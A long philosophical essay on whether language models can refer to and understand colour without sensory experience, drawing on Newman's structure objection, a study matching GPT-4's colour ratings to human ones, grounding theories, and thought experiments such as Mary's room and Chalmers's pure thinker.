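According to Newman, two systems have the same structure if you can pair their members so that two members of one system stand in its relation exactly when their partners stand in the other system's relation. His example is a group of people, some of whom know each other. If you draw a dot for each person and a line between the dots of any two who know each other, the drawing has the same structure as the group, although a dot is nothing like a person and a line is nothing like knowing someone.

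Structure in this sense is very easy to come by. Suppose the group has twelve people, and take a box of twelve eggs. Assign each egg x to its own dot f(x) in the drawing, and define a relation R among the eggs:

R(x, y) if and only if a line joins f(x) and f(y)

The eggs now have the same structure as the group of people. The relation is artificial, but Newman's definition allows it, and the same method works for any structure and any collection with the right number of members. So if we say only that some relation or other gives a collection a certain structure, we say nothing about the collection except how many members it has. *Is Structure Not Enough* points out that this number is the only thing left for observation to discover.

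Newman argued that excluding relations that somebody made up by listing pairs would not help, because genuine relations are almost as easy to find. Once the eggs have letters for names, for instance, "has a name from a different alphabet" is a genuine relation among them, and similar devices can produce any pattern. We also cannot restrict the claim to important relations, because we cannot compare their importance when we know only which pairs they connect. Newman concluded that a claim about structure is informative only if we already know which relation it is about. Readers usually take a letter that Russell sent him in April 1928 as a concession, although Landini (2017), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, argues that the printed text is missing a crucial "not".

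The internal states of a large language model are related in countless ways, so the claim that some relation among them has the structure of colour is almost trivial. Researchers usually make a more specific claim, such as that the distances between a model's embeddings match the perceived differences between colours. This claim is informative because it could easily have been false. But the researchers chose distance as the relation to examine, and they still have to explain why it matters to how the model works.

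### Twelve hues on a circle

Some knowledge of structure is worthwhile despite Newman's argument. Lutz (2017), in *Newman’s Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman’s Objection!*, distinguishes the empty claim that Newman criticized from more substantial knowledge, in which we know how the members of a collection are related but not which member is which.

For example, suppose twelve colours differ only in hue and are arranged like the hours on a clock face. A woman who knows the real colours receives a table of all 66 distances between them, without their names, and has to work out which one is red.

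She can't. Moving every hue on by one hour leaves all 66 distances unchanged, and so does flipping the clock face over. In a rearrangement that keeps every distance, red can go in any of the twelve places. The hue that was next to red clockwise must still be next to it, which leaves two possible places, and the distances then determine where the other ten go. That makes 12 × 2 = 24 rearrangements, including the one that moves nothing. Red lands on each place in exactly two of them, so the table gives her no better than a one-in-twelve chance of finding it.

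Real colours are less regular, which helps her. Suppose she also learns, for each pair of hues, which one is lighter. Strong yellow is lighter than any other strong hue, so she can identify yellow. Only two of the 24 arrangements keep yellow in its place, the correct one and a mirror image that swaps the reds on one side of it with the greens on the other. The distances between real colours then rule out the mirror image. For the standard screen colours (green has L\* 88, a\* −86 and b\* 83), yellow is 114 from red in CIELAB but only about 66 from green. With two irregularities like these, she can find red even though nobody has named any colour for her.

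### Matching colours without labels

In *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024) tested whether irregularities in people's judgements are enough to match colours between people and language models. In an earlier experiment, 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red-green colour blindness had rated pairs of 93 colours by how different the two looked, on a scale from 0 to 7. The researchers asked two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, for ratings of the same colours on the same scale. The models did not see the colours, because the prompt gave each one as a hex code, a six-character code for the amounts of red, green and blue in a screen colour.

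The matching method compares two tables of differences without any information about which row belongs to which colour. It looks for the matching that makes this sum, taken over all i, j, k and l, as small as possible:

Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ

Dᵢⱼ is the difference between colours i and j in the human ratings, and D′ₖₗ is the difference between colours k and l in the model's. Γᵢₖ is the weight with which the method matches human colour i to the model's colour k. The sum grows when the method matches a pair that people find similar with a pair that the model rates as very different. Kawakita and colleagues ran the search 500 times with different settings and starting points and kept the best result. They used the labels only after that, to count how many colours the method had matched with themselves, where guessing would get about one right.

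| Compared with people who have typical colour vision | Correlation | Colours matched, out of 93 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 85 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11 |
| CIELAB | 0.71 | 4 |
| Distances between the screen codes (RGB) | 0.60 | 5 |

The ratings of colour-blind people matched typical ratings for only 7 colours. CIELAB's poor result is surprising, because its distances correlate with people's ratings almost as well as GPT-4's answers do. Two tables can correlate well if they agree on the broad layout, such as reds being unlike blues, but matching individual colours depends on much finer detail. The poor results for CIELAB and RGB also make it unlikely that GPT-4 used one of these formulas to calculate its answers from the hex codes.

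GPT-4's success is weak evidence about what a model can learn from words, because OpenAI trained it on images as well as text. GPT-3.5, which learned only from text, matched 11 colours, well above chance, and when it was wrong, it often chose a similar colour. GPT-4 was probably also larger and had more training data, so nobody can say how much of the gap is due to images. The researchers also could not inspect the models' internal states and measured only their answers.

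The experiment shows that human judgements of colour are irregular enough for relations alone to identify most of the 93 colours. It does not remove Newman's objection, because Kawakita and colleagues knew that both tables were about colour and chose which relation to compare. If ratings of 93 cheeses happened to have the same pattern of differences as the colours, the same method would match each cheese to a colour, but nobody would conclude that the cheese ratings were about colours.

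### Correspondences that a system exploits

Explaining what makes a model's states about colours in particular requires looking at how the model uses them. A structural correspondence is a mapping under which relations among internal states mirror relations among things in the world. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, argues that such a correspondence gives internal states their content only if the system exploits it.

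His main example is the place cells in a rat's hippocampus. Each cell is most active when the rat is in a particular location, and cells for neighbouring locations tend to be active together, so the pattern of joint activity mirrors the layout of the rat's surroundings. According to several models of route planning, the rat's brain uses this pattern to find the shortest way to a goal. If so, the rat reaches its goal because the pattern fits the layout, and it would do worse if the fit were poorer.

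Williams breaks exploitation down into causal sensitivity and success relevance. A system is causally sensitive to a relation among its internal states if that relation affects what the system does. The philosopher Nicholas Shea imagines neurons whose slight differences in colour happen to mirror some relation among things around us. These differences would represent nothing, because nothing in the brain responds to the colour of neurons. Likewise, to represent anything, the distance between a model's embeddings for "red" and "orange" has to affect its later calculations. Williams adds that researchers must check this separately for each relation, since a model might be sensitive to one vector being added to another but not to distances in general.

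Success relevance concerns the other side of the mapping, which is what the system represents. The system's success has to depend on it. Distances between states of a frog's brain might by chance mirror the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, and the frog's brain might be sensitive to the distances between its own states. But the frog would catch no fewer flies if the asteroids moved, so its brain states don't represent them.

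This is a good answer to Newman's objection. Of the countless relations between a model's states, only some affect its behaviour, and only some of the things those relations might mirror affect whether the model succeeds. A relation that someone merely defines among twelve eggs, by contrast, doesn't affect what happens to the eggs.

Showing that a text-only model tracks colour itself is harder. Williams points out that its internal states might instead mirror the statistics of colour words. People use "crimson" and "scarlet" in similar sentences because the colours are similar, so the pattern of word use resembles the pattern of the colours. A model that tracked only the words would therefore match the colours as a by-product. Word use would explain its success, and the match with colours would add nothing to that explanation.

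In principle the two explanations make different predictions, because word use and colour do not always agree. Writers often mention black and white together, although no two colours are further apart in lightness, and they call pale yellow wine white. Williams proposes changing a model's internal states to fit either word use or the world more closely, and seeing which change improves its performance more.

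### What counts as success

That test works only if we know the model's task. Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, and for a while hardly anyone hears about it. When asked for the capital of Poland, a model outputs "Warsaw". It has failed if its task is to answer factual questions, but succeeded if its task is to predict what people write next, because most people still write "Warsaw". The same would be true if a disease turned all the world's tomatoes blue overnight and the model still described them as red.

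Williams decides between such descriptions by looking at how the system came to behave as it does. Frogs snap at small dark things in the air because those things were usually flies, and therefore food. A frog that swallows a small dark pellet has made a mistake, even though small dark objects are what trigger its snap.

For a language model, the corresponding history is its training. Next-word training changes the model according to whether it made the actual next word probable, so it rewards the model for predicting a common sentence even if the sentence is false. A model with no other training therefore has the task of producing probable text. Most chatbots are also trained on human feedback, in which people rank answers. People often prefer answers because they are true, so the truth of those answers helps explain why the model now tends to give answers like them. Williams concludes that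 we should judge these chatbots by whether what they write is true and appropriate, and that we have more reason to expect them to develop internal states whose function is to match the world than we do for models trained only on next words.

He does not rule out such states in a model trained only to predict the next word. For instance, to predict what someone who knows little geography would write, a model might first work out the correct capital and then give a different answer. Representing colours correctly might likewise be a step towards predicting the next colour word.

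The two kinds of training seem to differ less sharply than Williams suggests. The people who compare answers reward what they believe, so if they had not heard about Kraków either, they would reward "Warsaw". Human feedback makes truth the standard only as far as these people know it or check it. Sighted people know the colours of tomatoes and bananas very well, but many would be unsure how a tomato looks under a green lamp and might well prefer whichever answer sounded more confident.

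### Two conditions for reference

The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière make a more optimistic case in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They distinguish five things that researchers call grounding, including links to the senses, links between words, and agreement between speakers about what they mean. They argue that the problem for language models is referential grounding, the connection between an internal state and the thing in the world it represents. Cojocariu (2026) agrees in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’* that referential grounding is the right kind of grounding to ask about but holds that the problem remains unsolved.

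Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for referential grounding. A state must carry information about the thing it represents through some causal connection, and a history of selection must have given the state the function of carrying that information. The causal connection can be long. For example, light from a ripe tomato reaches a gardener's eye, she writes that her tomatoes have turned red, and a developer later trains a model on her sentence. People also depend on long causal connections when they learn about quarks or ancient cities from books. But Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that language models depend on such connections for everything, which makes them substantially different from animals.

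Williams sees a difficulty here. People often talk about things that are absent, past or imaginary, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby. Coelho Mollo and Millière locate the connection in patterns of use across a whole language, which have developed to fit the world. This makes their view easier to defend than if it relied on single words. Yetman (2025), in *Text as a source of perceptual signal*, goes further and argues that text can be a source of information, as light and sound waves are, and that recent language models can receive it. He adds that this alone would not make them perceivers.

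For the selection condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's immediate function, predicting the next token, from further functions it fulfils by doing so. They imagine developers who ask people to choose the more truthful answer in each of many pairs, then adjust the model to make such answers more probable. This training preserves internal states that carry correct information about the world because they help produce true answers, so carrying that information becomes their function. The model need not always be right, since a state can have the function of tracking the colour of lemons even if it does so badly.

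Coelho Mollo and Millière are more cautious about models trained only to predict the next word. Each situation can be described in many ways, so a model can often predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising sentences. A model trained only on records of moves in the board game Othello developed internal states that track the board and influence its predictions. But Othello has strict rules and a fixed set of pieces, and they expect this kind of grounding only in limited domains. Colour is an intermediate case, because it has a stable structure that people with typical vision share, but no strict set of rules governs every sentence about it.

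If these conditions are correct, a system's states can refer to things without a camera or a body, because a text-only model can meet both conditions. Having a camera or a body is also not enough. A model that receives images may learn only about patterns of pixels if its training never rewards anything more, and a language model that gives orders to a robot does not refer to more things just because the robot moves. On this account, Searle's symbols still lacked a function when he imagined himself inside the robot, because connecting the camera did not give them one. In a 2026 summary of their argument, Coelho Mollo and Millière note that some newer robot policies are a more interesting case, because their training selects internal states that help the robot act successfully.

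*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) objects that language models circumvent the grounding problem rather than solve it. It argues that a model inherits a structure that people gave to text by dealing with the world, and cannot ground anything itself. Both sides agree that the model's connection to the world runs through people, so they disagree mainly about whether borrowed information can give a state a function. It seems that it can, since a student who has only read about quarks uses that information to answer questions about them, and we accept that she is thinking about something. However, she could in principle check what she read in a laboratory, which a text-only model could not do.

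Even if a model meets both conditions, it may understand very little, since the fruit-sorting machine meets them too. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that having internal states with content does not entail understanding language or having a mind. They also think a model's states might represent features of the world for which humans have no concept. For operational understanding, a model needs more than reference. It must have a network of such states and draw correct conclusions from them, which is roughly what Piantadosi and Hill mean by a conceptual role.

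### Borrowing reference from a community

A word can also be about something in a simpler way that requires very little of the speaker. The philosopher Hilary Putnam observed that many people who use the words "elm" and "beech" cannot tell the two trees apart and know nothing that distinguishes them. But if such a person points at an elm and says "This is a beech", what she says is false, so her word "beech" must refer to beeches. It does because English speakers have long used it for beeches, and because she means by it whatever tree experts mean.

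In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) argue that a word's history can fix what it refers to when a language model uses it, even if the model has no access to that history, as in their Peano example. They also imagine Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a screen that displays text and sends his replies, and who over time becomes a competent correspondent. Most people would accept that he has joined the community of English speakers and that his words refer to things outside the chamber. If he wrote "Are ripe tomatoes red?", he would be asking about tomatoes and the color red.

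Whether language models belong to a linguistic community in the same way remains open. Mandelkern and Linzen think the models' ordinary use of language supports the view that they do. But they accept that a speaker may need at least an implicit intention to use words as the community does, and they do not claim to have shown that models have one. They also limit their argument to whether the words refer, and leave open whether the model itself refers to anything when it produces them. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, similarly defends only a derivative kind of reference that depends on human language.

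A community's shared words also solve the problem of the twelve hues, even on a regular circle. If people already use "red" for one of the points, only two of the 24 arrangements remain, and if they use "orange" for the next point, only the correct one is left. A model that adopts people's words also adopts these labels.

Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment challenges the idea that conceptual roles determine meaning. He imagined a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is a different chemical, XYZ, that looks and tastes like water. Before anyone knows chemistry, people on both planets draw the same conclusions from sentences containing "water". Yet they refer to different liquids, because their words have different histories. If Putnam is right, a conceptual role cannot by itself determine what a word refers to.

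The two accounts can still be combined if each explains a different thing. The community determines which colour the word "red" refers to, and the speaker's own network of concepts determines how much she understands about it. Someone who can only repeat that a certain tree is a beech refers to beeches but understands almost nothing about them. A model that only repeated sentences about red would be in the same position. It would also need the network of concepts to work out how a tomato looks under a green lamp.

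### What structure leaves unexplained

If a similarity structure were all there is to seeing colour, there would be a strong case that GPT-4 sees colour as most people do, and a much weaker case that a colour-blind person does. Yet hardly anyone would conclude that GPT-4 knows better than a colour-blind person what it is like to see red. The obvious explanation is that a system can produce the right similarity ratings without having the experiences that lead people to give them.

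Kawakita and colleagues say only that one typical person's red is another's "from a structural perspective". They also compared group averages, and questions about individuals will require further work, according to a University of Tokyo press release on the research.

Similar doubts apply to studies that involve only people. Kyoto University's *Do you see what I see?* (2025) reports that researchers asked children aged 3 to 12 and adults to rate the similarity of nine colours, and inferred that young children experience colours in nearly the same way as adults. Bosten and Franklin (2025), in *Do color similarity judgments vary with age*, reply that it is unclear what, if anything, such ratings can reveal about qualia, the felt qualities of experience. We can at least assume that people have some experience behind their ratings, but whether a language model does is in dispute.

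Because the relations between colours are irregular, one person cannot see red wherever another sees green while all those relations stay the same. But this argument assumes that both people experience something. A printed table of colour differences has the same structure without experiencing anything. Newman thought that we know the qualities of our own perceptions as well as their structure.

Those who hold that understanding lies in structure and use can reply that operational understanding does not require experience, so their theory need not explain experience. But they then have to accept that Nordby and a colleague with normal colour vision understand colour equally well if they know and use the same relations among colours, even though only the colleague has seen colour.

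## The case that understanding without experience is real but incomplete

Many philosophers think that a system without senses can understand a great deal about colour but still lacks something that anyone who has seen a ripe tomato has. It is hard to say what. If the system lacks knowledge, we should be able to say what that knowledge is about, and perhaps write a test question that the system would get wrong. If it lacks only an experience, it is not obvious why its understanding should count as incomplete.

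### Mary's first sight of red

Mary, McSweeney's example of phenomenal understanding, comes from a 1982 article by the philosopher Frank Jackson. She lives in a black-and-white room with only a black-and-white television to learn from, and she acquires all the physical information there is about what happens when people look at tomatoes or the sky and call them "red" or "blue". Jackson's 1986 version gives her the whole of a completed physics, chemistry and neurophysiology, including what causes what and what role each brain state plays. Jackson thought that when she left the room, or was given a colour television, she would obviously learn what it is like to see red, and he commented that she "will not say 'ho, hum'" (University at Buffalo, *Jackson quotes*, 2009).

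Most people share this intuition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* describes a survey in which 82% of respondents said that Mary, before leaving the room, would not know what it is like to see red.

Jackson was arguing against physicalism, the view that everything, including the mind, is physical. Mary already knew every physical fact about colour vision and then learned a further fact, so he concluded that some facts are not physical. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* identifies nine controversial assumptions in this reasoning. But the story also supports a weaker claim, that someone can learn everything descriptions convey about colour vision and still lack some knowledge of it.

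The modest claim is compatible with physicalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of John, who is in Amsterdam but has forgotten that he is John and believes he is in Venice. He may still know that John is in Amsterdam. When he learns that he is in Amsterdam himself, he gains knowledge, but arguably no new fact about where anybody is. Only the modest claim matters for language models, because they too learn from descriptions. If Mary lacks something because she learned about colour only from descriptions, a text-only model lacks it too, and probably lacks more, since Mary can see shapes and shades of grey.

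The point applies to smell as well as colour. In 1925 the philosopher C. D. Broad imagined an archangel with unlimited mathematical skill who could perceive the structure of atoms. The archangel could work out what ammonia does to the lining of the nose and to the nerves behind it. Broad thought the archangel still could not predict what ammonia smells like unless it had smelled ammonia or someone had told it.

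Jackson later changed his mind. In *Postscript on Qualia*, he explains that seeing red leaves a memory trace, which sustains our knowledge of what red is like. The trace has purely physical causes, and he argues that we should not hold opinions that go beyond what the best theory of their causes requires. So he now thinks that what Mary learns cannot go beyond the physical facts, and that in principle she could have deduced it. He also tries to explain why it seems otherwise. To find out that a drug slows a disease, we have to put together information from many places, whereas experience gives us equally complicated information all at once, so we mistake it for information about something simple beyond the physical facts.

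Frank Jackson still thinks that Mary changes when she leaves the room. By 2003 he held that she enters a new kind of representational state, and that knowing what it is like to be in that state is presumably being able to recognise, remember and imagine it.

Daniel Dennett denies that Mary would be surprised. If her captors tried to trick her with a blue banana, he argues, she would notice immediately that it was the wrong colour, because she knows everything about how colours affect people. Even if he is right, she might be using that knowledge to identify a colour she had never been able to picture, and still be learning how it looks.

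### Four accounts of what she gains

On Jackson's original account, Mary learns a new fact. Chalmers similarly holds in *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief* that she lacks factual knowledge of what it is like to see red. A text-only model would then lack at least one fact about colour vision, however much it read.

The missing fact, what it is like to see red, might never cause a wrong answer. In 1958 the philosopher Herbert Feigl imagined a Martian who could predict everything people do and say when they hear a joke or commemorate an armistice, although it had no sense of humour and no piety. Likewise, if Mary can predict every word that a sighted person would write about red, she can write those words herself. A text-only model predicts such words less accurately, but its mistakes would come from poor prediction and would not be evidence about the missing fact.

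Martine Nida-Rümelin's example of Marianna shows that Mary learns two things at once, what blue looks like and that it is the colour of the sky. Marianna leaves her black-and-white room for a second room with abstract paintings and chairs in arbitrary colours, but no bananas and no view of the sky. She then looks at red, blue, green and yellow slides and wonders which one shows the colour other people see in a clear sky. She has now experienced blue, but does not know that it is the colour of the sky.

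Knowledge of structure could help her with this second step. If she knows how all the colours are related, and they look the same to her as to other people, she can probably work out which slide is blue, much as the woman with the table of distances found red. In her first room, Mary has the same table but no colours to match it with, and a text-only model has no colours either. Experiments can test whether newly sighted patients are able to match what they see to what they already knew.

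#### Abilities

The philosopher David Lewis thought that Mary gains no new information. His own example was Vegemite, an Australian yeast spread, whose taste no amount of chemistry or physiology can teach. Lewis (1983), in *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, argues that this is because lessons cannot give people the abilities to recognise the taste, imagine it, and predict their own behaviour by imagining it. Someone who knows the taste can easily tell, for example, whether they would eat a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. Laurence Nemirow had proposed a similar account, on which knowing what an experience is like is knowing how to imagine having it. Schwarz, in *What the Ability Hypothesis Is Not*, warns that Lewis used "information" in a special sense, so his claim does not necessarily mean that Mary gains no knowledge of any kind.

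Lewis illustrated the idea with an imaginary machine that combines two devices, as a clock radio does. The first is a smart data bank, which stores what people tell it, reasons with it and answers questions. The second recognises patterns by making a template of each new pattern and comparing later patterns with it. The machine may not be able to make a template from a description in the data bank. If it has a full description of a pattern it has never encountered, it lacks an ability, or at most it has the information in a form it cannot use. Lewis suggested that people might be rather like that.

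His data bank is a fair description of a text-only model, and on his account the model's lack should be easy to notice. It cannot name the colour of a red card it is shown, because it cannot see the card at all. Some of the other abilities are less of a problem. From thousands of reports about Vegemite, a model could predict fairly well whether a particular person would want a second helping, without imagining the taste.

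Recognition is a poor test of what Lewis had in mind, at least for machines. Working only from a description, a programmer or a text-only model can write a short rule that labels a patch of an image "red" when its red value is high and its green and blue values are low. A camera running this rule would have a template for red that came entirely from a description, and nobody would conclude that it knew what red was like. Lewis could reply that he meant recognising experiences of red, while the camera recognises red surfaces. But then we would have to find out whether a machine has experiences before we could say whether it has the ability, and a correct answer about a card does not show whether it has them.

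Some human cases also do not fit the account. The philosopher Earl Conee imagined Martha, who is extremely good at visualising a shade between two others she has seen. She has never seen cherry red, but someone tells her that it lies midway between burgundy red and fire red. She is now able to imagine cherry red, but Conee argues that she does not know what it is like until she does so. Conversely, a woman who could not visualise anything would still know what green was like while she stared at a green wall.

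Janet Levin objected that seeing an unfamiliar colour also teaches us facts, such as which other colours it resembles. Michael Tye replied that we can learn such facts without seeing the colour. If he is right, a text-only model might have the facts Levin mentions.

#### Acquaintance and new concepts

Conee himself proposed that Mary gains acquaintance, which he considered a third kind of knowledge besides knowing facts and having skills. Being acquainted with a quality means being aware of it in the most direct way possible, which for the look of red means experiencing it. This resembles the first of Grimm's three ways of knowing the New York subway. *Acquaintance and Phenomenal Concepts* defends a closely related view, that knowing what an experience is like requires only having it.

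If a text-only model has no experiences, it has no acquaintance with red, but this might not affect anything it does. Martha could answer the same questions just before she pictured cherry red as she could just after. Brie Gertler objects that if the look of red is a physical property of experiences, Conee has not explained why having an experience should be the most direct way to know it. Acquaintance by itself also seems to contribute little to understanding, since the toddler staring at a red balloon is acquainted with red but understands little about it.

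The fourth account is that Mary comes to know an old fact through a new concept. People can know that the morning star is a planet without knowing that the evening star is one, although both are Venus. Similarly, Mary already knew about experiences of red under a scientific description, and now she can also think of them as "that kind of experience". Brian Loar holds that the new concept is recognitional. Having it means being able to recognise the experience while undergoing it, and the concept refers to the experience because the experience triggers it. Levin's *What is a Phenomenal Concept?* reports that most recent physicalist replies to Jackson take this approach.

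A text-only model might have a detailed theoretical concept of seeing red, but nothing in it would trigger Loar's concept unless it had experiences. Its writing would hardly reveal this, because people have written sentences like "So that's what red looks like!" and the model could produce them in the right contexts.

Derek Ball and Tye have argued that there are no such special concepts. They hold that Mary had the ordinary concept of seeing red all along, because she deferred to the people around her who used the words. Torin Alter replied that someone can have a concept in this way without mastering it, and that Mary masters hers only when she leaves the room. Given that distinction, a system could have the concept of red in part.

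These accounts therefore differ less than they seem to. Only the ability account predicts an obvious failure, and a camera can fix much of it without settling whether anything experiences red. Chalmers suggests that if Mary were a perfect reasoner, she might not be able to answer any new questions after her release, though she might answer the old ones faster. An ordinary scientist would benefit more, because she could picture the colours when it was too hard to calculate whether a pale orange is closer to pink or to yellow. Real models are not perfect reasoners either, so they may make mistakes because they lack this shortcut, even when the right answer follows from their training text.

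### Thinkers that never sense anything

Defenders of the middle position also have to show that a system without senses can think. Chalmers tries to do this by arguing against the claim that thinking requires having had the capacity to sense. He defines "sense" broadly, counting outside input, sensory experience or picture-like representation as enough on its own, and he includes the bodily senses. This makes the claim harder to refute, because fewer beings then count as lacking senses.

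Chalmers starts from a thought experiment by the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna. A man comes into existence fully formed, floating in still air, with his eyes covered and his limbs spread so that they do not touch. Avicenna thought the man would know that he existed but not that he had arms and legs. The floating man still has senses that he is not using, so Chalmers goes further and imagines a pure thinker, which has never had senses and cannot form mental images. It might be a computer that thinks only about arithmetic and proves that there are infinitely many prime numbers.

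We can imagine a being that thinks without senses, with no apparent contradiction. Chalmers holds that what we can conceive in this way is possible unless there is a defeater, a specific reason to think that the appearance is misleading. The most important candidate is that thinking has a hidden essence. Scientists might discover that all human thinking involves some underlying process that needs senses, and conclude that this process is thinking. A computer without senses would then only be "schminking", doing something that resembles thought. Chalmers replies that a being that meets every conceptual requirement for thinking is thinking, even if it does so very differently from us. Even if we call it schminking, he considers it just as good as thinking in many ways.

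He then considers several theories that might provide a defeater. Each has a weak version, which applies to some thinking, and a strong version, which applies to all thinking. Only the strong version would rule out pure thinkers.

| What all thinking supposedly requires | Chalmers's answer |
|---|---|
| Sensory representations | Plausible for red but not for numbers. Even if it held for every human concept, that would say little about non-human thinkers. |
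| Relations to the environment | Plausible for "water", as Twin Earth suggests. A thinker who defers to nobody could apparently still think that two plus two is four. |
| Tools outside the head, such as notebooks | The usual argument compares using tools with thinking inside the head, so it assumes that some thinking happens there. |
| A body or bodily movement | Arithmetic may require mental action, but it is much less plausible that it requires movement. |

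Many philosophers distrust the step from what we can conceive to what is possible, and Chalmers himself calls his arguments far from conclusive. But even if we reject the argument from conceivability, anyone who argues that language models cannot think because they have no senses needs one of the strong versions, and the available evidence mostly supports the weak ones. Language models might still fail to think for other reasons, and Chalmers says he has not argued that they do think.

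Chalmers thinks a pure thinker could have concepts of itself, of truth, of objects and their parts, and of causes and laws, as well as of arithmetic. It could wonder whether something outside it causes its thoughts, or suppose that the world contains three quantities related by certain equations. He calls such concepts structural and contrasts them with concepts that come from experience, such as the full concept of red that Mary acquires when she leaves her room. A pure thinker would probably have no concept of Barack Obama, because nothing connects it to him.

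Language models receive input from outside, unlike a pure thinker, so Chalmers proposes a closer comparison, which he calls a pure thinker/talker. It has no sight, hearing or touch, but it can take in language through some digital channel, understand it and reply. If it receives "Obama is from Hawaii" and many similar sentences, it can come to think about Obama, much as we come to think about people we have only read about. It can learn scientific laws from what others say. It can also use "that person" to refer to someone it cannot perceive, by picking up the phrase from a speaker who can perceive them.

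A machine that learned about perception only from symbols would still have a partial grasp of "red", "painful" and "loud". It could know that shouting is louder than whispering, and by how many decibels, and for the rest it could defer to people who can hear. Its concepts of walking, dancing and singing would have similar gaps, and no description would give it the practical knowledge of how to ride a bicycle.

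Chalmers is less sure about space. He is inclined to think that part of our ordinary concept of space comes from perceiving it, and that a pure thinker would have only the mathematical part. That part is enough for many tasks, including any calculation with CIELAB coordinates.

### Is the missing part understanding?

Those who think that understanding consists of structure and use can accept nearly all of this and still deny that understanding without experience is incomplete. A heart specialist who has never had a heart attack may understand heart attacks better than any of her patients. Zoologists know far more than bats do about how echolocation works, although, as Thomas Nagel pointed out, they do not know what it is like for a bat to perceive by echo. Jackson's 1982 article also describes Fred, who sees a colour that nobody else can. Everyone else is to Fred roughly what Mary is to us,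 but we would not usually say that the rest of us therefore only partly understand colour.

The heart specialist's patients might object that she understands the disease but does not really understand what they went through. Nordby and McSweeney use "understand" in this sense, as did Nemirow. The New Atlantis quotes him as saying that some modes of understanding consist in acquiring abilities, and that someone understands the experience of seeing red if they can visualise red at will. Robert Howell describes Mary as gaining "further understanding" of the world when she leaves her room.

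The disagreement seems to be largely about what Mary is supposed to understand. She already knows enough to work out how a tomato will look to a camera or a colour-blind shopper under a green lamp, but she lacks the most important part of the answer to what it is like to see one. Gilbert Harman would reject this division because he thinks Mary does not even have the concept of what it is for an object to be red, so the gap affects her understanding of tomatoes as well as of people. But it is hard to find a question about tomatoes that she would get wrong because of this gap, which suggests that her operational understanding is intact.

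Machines might also lack the experience of understanding. In *Do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?*, Chalmers (2023) distinguishes behaving as if one understands from experiencing as if one understands. He thought the language models of the time might do the first without the second, and that whether they really understood would at some point become a question about words.

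Mary has this second kind of experience, the experience of understanding. When she works out why the sky is blue, she presumably feels that she understands it, although she has never seen blue. Nordby surely had such experiences too. A text-only model may have neither the experience of colour nor the experience of understanding, so Mary and Nordby are imperfect guides to what it would lack. Anyone who thinks real understanding has to feel like something will not accept that a machine in Mary's position really understands, and giving the machine a camera would not obviously help.

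### How partial is partial?

The middle position depends on the idea that a concept can be partly possessed, so it needs an account of where partial possession begins and ends. In *Knowing What It's Like*, the philosopher Andrew Lee argues that knowledge of what experiences are like comes in degrees. He imagines a Ms Scarlet, who lives in Mary's situation until her captors let her spend five minutes a day looking at 100 labelled chips in different shades of red. On the second day she still confuses scarlet with vermilion or crimson, but after a hundred days she rarely does. The usual telling of Mary's story implies that she knew what scarlet was like as soon as she saw it, which leaves it unclear what improved. Lee answers that she knew approximately what it was like at first and came to know it more exactly.

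He compares three professors who are equally expert on colour. Professor Rainbow has excellent colour vision, Professor Gray sees only in shades of grey, and Professor Black has no eyes. Professor Gray can tell, by trying to imagine scarlet, that seeing it is more like seeing grey than like hearing a trumpet. Professor Black has less basis for that judgment, and Locke's blind man had even less.

Lee turns this into a measure that he calls purity. A concept of an experience rules out some candidates for what the experience might be like and leaves others open:

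purity = candidates ruled out ÷ all candidates

If there were 1,000 candidate experiences and someone's concept of scarlet ruled out all but 20, the concept's purity would be 0.98. The real number of candidates depends on how finely we divide up experiences, so the measure is more useful for comparing people than for giving anyone a score.

Most sighted people would fall short of 1, because they cannot reliably tell scarlet from very similar reds, and many could not say how imagining it differs from imagining vermilion. Lee sees no principled threshold for mastery below perfect exactness. We say that someone knows what scarlet is like when their knowledge is exact enough for the purpose, just as "this afternoon" is sometimes a good enough answer to when a seminar starts. So nearly everybody has only a partial concept of nearly every shade.

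This helps the middle position, because a category can be useful without sharp edges. But Lee's scale may not include language models. To be on it, a system has to think of an experience as an experience. Lee suspects that a zombie, an imaginary being that behaves like a person but experiences nothing, could not do that. If he is right about zombies, and text-only models have no experiences, then the models' concepts of seeing red fall outside the scale rather than at its low-purity end.

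Such a model could still possess the concept of red partially in Chalmers's sense, through structure and deference. This also comes in degrees, from knowing only that red is a colour to knowing its place among all the others, but moving up this scale does not by itself move a system up Lee's. Nordby was high on Chalmers's scale and low on Lee's. The claim that a language model "partly understands red" could refer to either scale.

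### If a machine had experiences

A multimodal model receives both images and text as sequences of binary numbers. Chalmers points out that someone could write out all of an image's data as text and give it to a text-only model, which might process it just as well if it were powerful enough. The human brain handles pictures and sentences very differently, so it is unsurprising that they bring different experiences. The difference is much smaller in a model, so it is puzzling why image files should come with experiences of colour if text files do not.

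Chalmers describes three possible answers to whether text-only and multimodal models have sensory experiences. The first is that neither kind does. The second is that both can, at least when the text-only model is processing an image encoded as text. The third is that only the multimodal model does, because images and text play different roles inside it. He tentatively favours the second but leaves the question open. If the first is correct, a camera would improve a model's access to colours without giving it any experiential grasp of them. If the third is correct, a camera might supply the experiential grasp that Mary lacked.

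If a model did have experiences when it processed an image of a tomato, it still might not know what it is like for a person to see red, because its experiences might be unlike any of ours. Like Marianna, it would have experiences of its own but no guarantee about how they relate to anyone else's. Red might look different to it than it does to us even if its experiences were related to one another exactly as ours are.

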